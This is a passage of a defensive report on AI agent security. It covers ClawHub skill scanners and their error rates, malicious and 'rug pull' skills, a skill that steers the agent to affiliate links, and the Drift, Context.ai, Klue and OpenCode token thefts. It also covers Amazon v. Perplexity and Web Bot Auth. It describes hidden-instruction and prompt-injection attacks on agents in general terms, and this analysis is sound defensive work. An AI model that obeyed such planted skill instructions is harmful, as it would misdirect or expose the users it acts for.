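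ClawHub expanded its checks in June. As OpenClaw explains, an AI judge now weighs the publisher's history and the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, OpenClaw's own search for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for problems such as hidden instructions. SkillSpector's warnings alone do not block a skill. Each skill also comes with a card showing who published it and what the checks found.

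OpenClaw's user guide *Security Audits* says the main test is whether a skill's name, summary, requested permissions and contents fit together. A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, which the guide says is no guarantee. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* adds that ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's skills and directs reports of flaws in their code to the publishers. The official MCP registry, by contrast, does not yet scan servers' code.

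*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined the results for 67,453 skills. The judge classified 206 as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. A warning on 38% of a catalogue gives users little help in choosing, and they may soon learn to ignore it.

The three scanners rarely agreed. Only 468 skills had flags from all three, and 82% of flagged skills had a flag from just one. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that each scanner looks for a different kind of risk. This is plausible, as VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills judged malicious and SkillSpector only 7%, as one would expect if most of those skills contained conventional malware. But the published labels come from the judge, which saw the scanners' results before deciding, and no human checked the labels. The data therefore can't show how much of the disagreement is error.

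### How well scanners work

Researchers have also tested scanners on skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Several of these tests include Cisco's open-source scanner, which can run with or without AI analysis. Guo and colleagues used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *SkillSentry* (2026) report further results.

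| Test | Mode of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Without AI | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | Without AI | 36% | 10% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local mode | 3–8% | About 1% or less |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With AI | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | With AI | 93% | 37% |
| *SkillSentry* | With AI | 97% | 54% |

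The tests use different samples and may turn a scanner's alerts into a verdict in different ways, which probably explains much of the spread. A vendor could truthfully quote almost any of these numbers. When it uses AI, the scanner consistently catches most malicious skills but also flags between a third and two thirds of harmless ones.

Guo and colleagues explain that false alarms are so common because many legitimate skills, like malicious ones, install helper programs, run commands or ask for access tokens. A scanner therefore has to check whether the action fits the skill's advertised task. Attacks written purely as instructions are even harder to detect. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, caught 99% of attacks that relied on code but 75% of those that relied on text.

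The best scanner in their test, from the software company Sentry, caught 98% of malicious skills but also flagged 23% of harmless ones. If those rates had held on ClawHub in mid-February, and Koi's count was right, the scanner would have caught about 810 malicious skills and flagged about 2,300 harmless ones, so roughly three in four of its warnings would have been false.

VirusTotal had almost no false alarms (4 in 4,000), but it caught only 22% of the malicious skills. Its detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on the skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from the wild. Most of those used the same malware trick, whereas the researchers had generated most of the full set to cover a wider range of attacks. Good results against a past campaign therefore don't guarantee that a scanner will catch the next one.

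Some evidence suggests that detection is improving. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that AI-Infra-Guard finds nearly all malicious skills when it runs on the strongest AI models, though it was tested on a benchmark that the paper itself introduces. Another approach is to run a skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. Truong-Le and colleagues combined this with other evidence and caught 68 of 80 malicious skills, while wrongly flagging 5 of 60 harmless ones. They note that a single run may not trigger everything a skill can do.

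### Tools that change after approval

A check at installation covers only what the tool contains that day. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rug pull" for a tool that starts out benign and turns malicious in an update. The Postmark package did this, so even a perfect review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong.

A skill's behaviour can also change without an update. Unit 42 describes a skill that gave financial advice and fetched a list of products from its publisher's website each time it ran. The skill's instructions required the agent always to use the links on that list, which earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change what the agent recommended at any time without changing the files on ClawHub, so daily scans of those files would not reveal the change.

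Pinning is the most direct defence against a bad update. The user chooses an exact version of a tool, and nothing newer runs until the user decides to update. Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 of the Postmark package was safe, but anyone who first installed it after 17 September could have pinned the malicious version. Pinning wouldn't have helped against ClawHavoc, because its skills didn't need a later update to do harm. It can't prevent changes to the list that the financial skill downloaded, and it delays security fixes.

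Cryptographic signing lets a user check who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since. ClawHub had only proposed signing when Koc and colleagues described its checks. A signature would not have exposed the Postmark package as malicious, because the developer published under what Koi says was his real name. It could have shown that he wasn't Postmark, but only to users who checked, and there was no official npm package for comparison. Signing would probably do more on ClawHub, where a few accounts published much of the malware. If a verified identity were hard to obtain, a banned publisher would have more trouble returning under another name.

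Some proposals would ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. This helps against a provider who later adds hidden instructions to the description, but it would not have helped in either of these cases. Koi found that only the added line changed in version 1.0.16, and the ClawHavoc skills already contained their harmful instructions when users installed them. Asking again after any code change would have caught the Postmark update if somebody had read the code each time. With 16 versions in about two days, most people would have started approving updates without reading them.

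*ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious OpenClaw skills, proposes that each skill declare the permissions it needs and that users confirm individual actions. The Postmark package could have accurately declared that it sends email, and a confirmation screen in the agent's application would have shown the recipients the agent chose but not the one the server added. Confirmation would have been more likely to stop ClawHavoc, since installing an unfamiliar program is a visible step. But the skills presented the installation as a normal requirement, and many users would have agreed to it.

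A private list of approved tools could have stopped both attacks. The deployer blocks any tool the organisation hasn't reviewed, and ideally the list names exact versions, so that an approved tool can't change unnoticed. A careful reviewer would have asked why Postmark's server came from an individual developer and why a YouTube skill needed a separate program. Hou and colleagues propose a shared version, a registry that admits only verified and traceable tools, agents and services.

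Either kind of list needs reviewers with enough time and skill. ClawHub alone receives thousands of new skills and updates a day, according to OpenClaw, which is far too many for people to read. A large company can restrict its staff to a few dozen tools and review each update, while the office manager's firm would probably have to rely on someone else's list. Even a good list wouldn't control the financial skill after approval. The reviewer would have to reject skills that take instructions from outside, or the firm would also have to check what the agent did while it ran.

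## The Salesloft Drift breach: stolen access to connected accounts

A firm that has vetted all its tools can still lose data if a tool provider loses the credentials the firm gave it. In August 2025 this happened to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites owned by the sales software maker Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their customers, sales and support requests. To maintain these connections, Drift held access tokens for the customers' Salesforce accounts and the refresh tokens that renew them. Attackers stole these tokens from Drift and used them to read the records.

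### Eleven days in August

The intrusion began months earlier, according to the security firm Mandiant, which investigated it for Salesloft. Salesloft has since merged with Clari, another sales software company, and Mandiant's findings are published on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where its developers keep their code. They downloaded some of the code and added a guest user. They then reached Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services and took customers' tokens. According to Mandiant's final summary, they also used Salesloft's own GitHub access tokens to search for stored secrets, so Salesloft's tokens helped them reach those of its customers.

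In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group report that the attackers exported data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the records in an account, then copied customer, user, sales and support records in bulk. They were mainly after more credentials, and searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People do leave credentials in sales and support records. In its *Customer Security Notification*, the software company Whatfix listed account notes containing "any shared credentials" among the data involved.

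Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) referred to "a small number of customers". Both may be accurate, since Salesforce has many customers and Google was counting potential victims. But a firm that read only Salesforce's notice would have had little idea of the scale.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft wrongly assured customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace. Larsen and colleagues advised every Drift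 customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

Salesforce had disabled the Drift app the day before, and its *Security Advisories* show that it disabled all other Salesloft connections on the 28th. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, four weeks after the first exports. By then it had replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. But some customers had connected Drift with API keys, long-lived codes that a customer copies from one service into another. Salesloft told those customers to revoke their own API keys at each service.

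### Who could see the misuse and who could stop it

The attackers sent their requests directly to Salesforce's API without using MCP, so an MCP gateway would not have recorded them. They didn't need to trick the chat agent either. That same month, Salesforce was making its own AI agents ask for human confirmation before actions such as resetting a password, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. That change is sensible, but it doesn't stop someone who queries the API with a stolen token, because those requests don't go through the agent.

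Each customer had approved Drift's connection, the tokens were valid, and the requests appeared to Salesforce to come from Drift. Four kinds of company had some ability to notice or stop the misuse.

| Company | Its part in the chain | What it could see | What it could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Approved Drift's connection | Its own Salesforce logs | Its own connection to Drift, and its API keys |
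| Salesloft | Stored the tokens | The intrusion into its own systems, but not requests that attackers sent to Salesforce from elsewhere | Drift's OAuth tokens for every customer, but not their API keys |
| Salesforce | Accepted the tokens and returned the data | Requests to every customer's account | The Drift app, for all customers at once |
| Google | Accepted the Drift Email tokens | Requests to the connected mail accounts | Those tokens and the whole connection |

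Salesforce was best placed to detect the theft, and some of the activity was suspicious. Some requests came from software that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", and many came through Tor, a network that hides its users' location. Salesforce says its security teams detected unusual activity. Even so, the tokens stayed valid for 12 days after the first known exports.

Each customer would have seen only the requests to its own account, which appeared to come from an application it trusted. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the problem on 23 August, then disconnected the app and invalidated Drift's tokens itself. It could have done this earlier but had no reason to. Workday also checked which of its own vendors used Drift, because a company that had never installed Drift could still have data in the Salesforce account of a supplier that had.

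The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained. Larsen and colleagues told customers to review those logs and to ask Salesforce for the queries the attackers had run. Customers therefore depended partly on Salesforce to find out what they had lost, and Salesforce had its own interest in how people understood the breach.

### Narrower, shorter-lived and bound tokens

Least privilege would have reduced the harm at each company but left the number of affected companies about the same. The stolen tokens evidently gave access to support cases as well as sales records. A chat agent that passes on sales enquiries might need to look up an account or add a contact, but many customers probably had no reason to let it read old support cases in bulk. With narrower tokens, the attackers would still have obtained business contacts, but probably far fewer of the passwords they wanted most.

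Access tokens that expired after an hour would barely have slowed the 11-day attack, because the attackers also had refresh tokens, which they could use to get new access tokens. Larsen and colleagues recommend shorter session timeouts, but the refresh tokens would have had to expire too. Even a one-day limit can give attackers enough time. In a similar breach in 2026, attackers harvested records over roughly 24 hours, according to Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data*. A one-hour limit would be much safer, but somebody would have to approve the connection again every hour, even overnight, because a website's chat agent has to work then too.

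A token can also be bound to a secret key that its holder keeps. The holder has to prove with every request that it has the key, so a copied token doesn't work without it. Standards for this exist, but the service and the vendor both have to adopt them. If Drift had stored the key next to the tokens, the attackers could have taken both. With the key in hardware that never releases it, they would have had to send their requests through Drift's own systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing.

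Salesforce accounts could already have used a cruder version of binding, accepting Drift's tokens only from the network addresses that genuine Drift traffic came from. Salesloft had a list of these addresses and told other companies to treat successful connections from any other address as suspect. The restriction would have blocked the known malicious requests, whatever the tokens' scope or lifespan. Clari/Salesloft now recommends it for Clari's own connections to Salesforce and calls it "simple, but highly effective". Of the available measures, it would probably have prevented the most damage for the least work, but each customer would have had to set it up before the attack.

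### Vercel, Klue and OpenCode in 2026

In April 2026, Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, disclosed that attackers had entered its systems through Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The tool let AI agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Attackers stole a token from Context.ai and used it to take over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account. From there they reached settings that customers had stored with Vercel, which can include database passwords and keys for other services. Customers can mark a setting as sensitive so that no one can read it back, and the attackers read only settings without that mark.

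Vercel's permission was weaker here than customers' permission in the Drift case. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a list of Vercel's suppliers would not have included Context.ai. An employee had granted access on Vercel's behalf, and Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed it.

The security company Trend Micro dates the original infection at Context.ai to about February. Context.ai discovered an intrusion in March, informed one customer and shut down the affected systems. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attackers had probably taken users' tokens as well. Shutting down a vendor's servers doesn't by itself cancel a stolen token, because another company, in this case Google, decides whether to accept it. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app so that other organisations could check for it, and warned that the compromise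 might affect hundreds of users.

A breach at Klue in June resembled Drift even more closely. The company sells an AI platform for tracking competitors, according to Martin, who writes for the news site Salesforce Ben. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that attackers got in on 11 June with an old credential Klue had created for an integration it later abandoned. They added code to Klue's systems that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services, including Clari. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Many were security companies, which presumably check their suppliers more carefully than most.

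Klue noticed the intrusion within about a day, much faster than Salesloft had. It had help from ReliaQuest, a security company that didn't use Klue but, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens*, was the first to detect suspicious activity. But Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found that the attackers had already collected tokens and begun querying accounts by the time Klue alerted customers on 13 June. Salesforce disabled the app on 17 June. Despite the faster detection, a vendor was still storing many customers' tokens where one forgotten credential could give access to them.

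API keys remain harder to cancel. On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into the part of OpenCode, an AI coding agent, that stores users' keys for AI models. The breach may have affected 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode told them the next day to revoke and replace their keys. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that some had already been charged hundreds of dollars, and some more than $1,000. The head of a security company quoted there recommends a spending cap at each model provider. A cap would limit the loss even after the agent's vendor had lost control of the key.

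### What customers learned and who pays

Salesloft's early notices, which concerned only Salesforce data, said that it had told all affected customers. The software company Elastic received no notice but investigated because it used Drift, and found that the attackers might have had access to one of its email accounts through Drift Email. Klue's first general alert did not say which customers were affected, and some staff at the security company Huntress received extortion emails three days later. Klue's chief executive published an account on 19 June, after outside security companies had begun to publish theirs (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*).

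The companies that accepted the tokens stressed that their own systems were sound. Salesforce said in 2025 that the Drift incident was not caused by a vulnerability in its core platform, and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) made much the same point about Klue. Salesforce described both apps as "installed by individual customers". Google referred questions about the Drift breach's impact to Salesloft or its customers. These statements are fair, but they don't settle whether a service that can see requests across all its customers' accounts should have to stop suspicious ones sooner.

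The breach has led to lawsuits over who should pay for it. In October 2025, plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in Georgia against Salesloft and AppFolio, which sells software to real estate businesses. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports that the case concerns more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's customers. Most of them had probably never heard of Drift. The real estate businesses had passed these people's data to AppFolio, and Salesloft's loss of a token allegedly exposed it.

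Salesforce faces a larger group of suits, at least 14 by September 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025). Much of this litigation concerns attacks separate from the Drift breach, in which criminals tricked people that year into giving them access to Salesforce data. A federal panel declined to combine the suits nationally, except for those against the credit agency TransUnion, noting that most complaints "do not mention Salesforce", as Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) reports. A judge in California then consolidated 13 of the cases against Salesforce, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce asked the court to dismiss them in May 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern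 District of California's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* lists a hearing for 29 October.

Any court deciding whether Salesloft was careless will need facts the company has not made public. CyberScoop, a security news site, pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account, or why it kept customers' tokens in the cloud environment the attackers reached. Mandiant's final summary, which Salesloft published after the investigation ended on 30 September, contains neither explanation.

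## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission a browser agent needs

Salesforce had agreed to accept Drift's tokens. A browser agent needs no such agreement because it works through a site's ordinary web pages, as the office manager's assistant did with the supplier's portal. Amazon objected to this use of its online shop, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine. The case produced the first US federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

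### How Comet shops on Amazon

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Milan Smith, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, describes what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then requests the next page. Amazon therefore receives an ordinary request from the customer's device, made through a signed-in account that may hold payment cards, delivery addresses and years of orders.

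Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the software making the request. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Amazon wanted a string that showed when the agent was active, which would also have let Amazon block it. Perplexity decided not to provide one.

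The dispute began before Comet's release. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised by Retail Insight Network, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Amazon says it first detected Comet's agent there in August 2025, and that Perplexity responded to its objections by releasing new versions that avoided detection. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string to get around a block. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", and Amazon sued four days later.

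### The friend's key and the bank's door

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 to protect government and financial computers, and later extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization and obtained information by doing so. "Access" concerns who entered the computer, and "authorization" concerns whether they had permission.

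The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered users' contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' agreement, it also had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power continued from other addresses. The court held that Power could at first reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough, but that it broke the law by continuing after the letter.

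The judges explained this with a story about a man who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend lends him the key, but the bank throws him out when he turns up with a shotgun. Having the key doesn't entitle him to go back in, because he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Facebook won because it had told Power directly to stay away.

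In the federal trial court, Judge Maxine Chesney applied the same reasoning to Comet. On 9 March 2026 she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon put up a $1 billion bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

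Chesney had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. Her short written order dealt only briefly with who had accessed Amazon's computers, a question that later became central to the appeal. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the appeal, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March.

### Why the appeals court said the user enters

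On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. The judges concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' consent.

Smith began with the wording of the law, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. That word covers people and companies, and the Assistant is neither. Smith called it a tool, "not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it may be. The remaining question was who had used the tool to gain access.

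In 2021, the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. Perplexity argued that its servers had never entered Amazon's, since they received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it. The judges agreed. They took their clearest account of the technology from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with several allies in support of Perplexity. Only the browser, which is on the user's machine, communicates with Amazon. On these facts, the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

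The rule of lenity supported the same conclusion. Courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused, and this rule matters in a civil case too because the CFAA means the same thing in both. The judges also worried that if Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy batteries might be aiding a federal crime. Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

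Amazon's main reply was that the customer only sets the goal, while Perplexity's servers choose the steps. This is partly right, since a person who asks for a cheap printer cartridge doesn't decide which pages to open or which seller to trust. But the judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. They left open whether Perplexity might "exercise control over the Assistant" in a way that did, and did not explain how much control that would take. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will now examine what each vendor does to help its agent, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

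The reasoning on California's law is less developed. That law also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed without permission, and Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the next request. Smith accepted that the law's definition of access might be broader, but he reached the same result in one paragraph, reasoning that the user was still the person gaining access.

The ruling also leaves the 2016 precedent in place. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and spent most of its analysis on authorization. In Amazon's case, it considered only access and did not reach authorization. A site that can show a vendor entered its computers can therefore still argue that the user's permission is not enough.

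### Agents that run on a vendor's servers

Much of this depends on Comet running on the user's computer, which many agents don't do. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works in a browser on a machine that OpenAI hosts, so its requests reach a shop from OpenAI's computers. A vendor with this design cannot say, as Perplexity could, that its servers never communicated with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's note for clients, concludes that agents which don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry more legal risk.

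The vendor would still have a defence. The customer chose the errand, and running the agent on OpenAI's computer instead of the customer's does not make it a person. Goldman mentions *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a video recorder that the cable company kept on its own premises. The court held that the customer who pressed the button, not the company, had made the recording. The comparison is of limited help to vendors, because the legal question in copyright is different and pressing "record" leaves much less open than asking an agent for a cheap cartridge.

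If a court decided that the vendor had entered the site, the next question would be whether the vendor was authorized to do so. A site that had already sent the vendor a clear refusal could then rely on *Power Ventures*, but it would still have to prove its losses, which Smith's opinion did not examine. The Ninth Circuit has not decided any of these questions for agents hosted by a vendor.

Two agents could thus click the same buttons in the same account, and only one might expose its maker to a hacking claim. Where the browser runs has practical consequences, though the distinction looks arbitrary from Amazon's side. A vendor that runs browsers for its customers usually has to hold their login sessions, and anyone who breaks in could use many accounts at once, as the thieves did with Drift's tokens. With a local browser, the sessions can stay on each customer's device. But a website can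 often recognise traffic from a vendor's servers and contact the vendor, whereas a local agent looks like the customer. The ruling gives vendors a legal reason to run agents in local browsers, where sites find them harder to spot.

### Amazon's objections and the user's choice of software

A shop that can't distinguish agents from customers can't set rules for agents. It can't slow them down, ask for an extra confirmation before an expensive purchase, or find out whether a disputed order was the customer's mistake or the software's. Amazon says applications that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

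Amazon also has reason to worry about security. A shopping agent reads product descriptions and reviews by strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection, while it is signed in to an account with a stored payment card. A flaw in a popular browser agent could affect many accounts on the same day, unlike one customer's carelessness, and Amazon would have to deal with the complaints. The evidence Amazon brought to court was weaker than this argument. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert had been unable to fully replicate the risks that security researchers had reported. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The judges also thought it speculative that customers would blame Amazon when an assistant they had chosen picked a poor deal.

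Perplexity's case begins with the customer's right to use their own account. Customers have always chosen their own browsers, and Perplexity compared the Assistant to one of them, Apple's Safari, which fills in addresses and card numbers at checkout. If using unwelcome software became hacking once a site sent its maker a letter, the owners of large sites could decide which browsers people use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's brief. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that researchers and journalists study online platforms with tools that also rely on users sharing access to their accounts. A broad reading of the CFAA could make those tools illegal too.

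Amazon may also have a commercial motive for blocking outside agents. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and has blocked dozens of outside agents while building its own shopping assistant. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. Amazon also sends its own agent to other companies' shops. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that, according to Amazon, this agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon therefore leaves it to brands to refuse its agent, while faulting the makers of other agents for not asking permission before entering its store.

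A right to choose one's software doesn't obviously include a right to hide it from the company whose site it visits. But Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agent was not welcome, so an honest user-agent string would have got the Assistant blocked, with much the same effect for Perplexity as removing it from the store.

The case also does not settle who is liable for a bad purchase. Smith wrote that the panel had not considered whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In a dispute over such a purchase, Amazon's records would show that a signed-in customer placed the order, but Perplexity received the screenshots and sent the instructions, so it may be the only company that could explain why the Assistant chose that item. Users may not want Perplexity to keep much of this data. Two Californians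 allege in a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026 that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history, according to International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

### What Amazon can still claim

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal left the August ruling in force and sent the case back to the trial court. Amazon can still win there, because the appeal concerned only a temporary order and the judges assessed Amazon's chances on the evidence so far.

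Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September. It relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), though Amazon still has to prove them.

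Both of these claims could test the limits of the August ruling. If Perplexity's employees used Amazon accounts to work on the agent, the company was arguably the user and couldn't point to a customer who had made the visit. And if the assistant on a phone reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers instead of the phone's own browser, the fact the Ninth Circuit relied on would be missing.

Amazon can also enforce its terms of service. In a footnote, Smith wrote that the ruling did not affect Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service for users. Customers accept those terms when they open an account, so Amazon can warn a customer who uses a forbidden agent, close the account, or in principle sue. Enforcing the terms against the agent's vendor is harder. Amazon would have to show that the vendor had accepted them too, perhaps when its staff opened accounts, or find another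 legal ground, such as a claim that the vendor induced customers to break their contracts.

The terms therefore put the user at risk first. Goldman worries that if sites rely on them more heavily, people who don't check what each site allows could incur legal liability by accident. He also thinks Amazon stated its wishes clearly, asks why the law shouldn't support them, and expects no easy answer. Businesses face the same risk. If the terms of the printing supplier's portal in the invoice example had banned agents, the office manager's firm would have broken its contract with the supplier by letting the assistant look up an order.

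The August ruling did not require Amazon to admit any agent. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers saw a notice that unauthorized agents break the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use those details without seeing them and runs in a secure virtual machine. If that machine is on Meta's servers, Muse would be a better test of the question about hosted agents than Comet was. Amazon has declined to say whether it will sue.

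Walmart gave Muse access, but through a gateway that controls how agents browse and buy, as Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* notes. Amazon's chief executive said in April that the company was talking to makers of shopping agents about an arrangement that would work for both sides.

### Web Bot Auth and WebMCP

The older ways of controlling automated visitors rely on bot operators to cooperate. A site can use a robots.txt file to ask particular bots to stay out, and Amazon added agents from several large AI companies to its own in August 2025, but the file is only advisory, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. User-agent strings are easy to fake. Any program can send Chrome's, and a malicious one could send the name of a respected agent.

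Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a cryptographic signature. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it on another site or after it expires. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature to identify the operator. It can then admit, restrict or block the agent.

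The Internet Engineering Task Force formed a working group to standardise the method in 2025, and companies began using the drafts before the group had finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks such signatures for the websites it protects. In October 2025, the same month Amazon's lawyers wrote to Perplexity, Amazon's cloud business added signing to the hosted browser it offers agent developers.

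Signing works best for hosted agents, because the operator can keep the secret key on its own servers. It is harder for a local browser such as Comet. If every copy contained the same key, somebody would soon extract it, so Perplexity would have to give each copy its own key or sign requests remotely. Like a signed A2A agent card, a signed request doesn't show what the customer has approved, and a site can still refuse the agent. Signing would have let Amazon block Comet more reliably, and since the August ruling Perplexity has less legal reason to sign its requests voluntarily.

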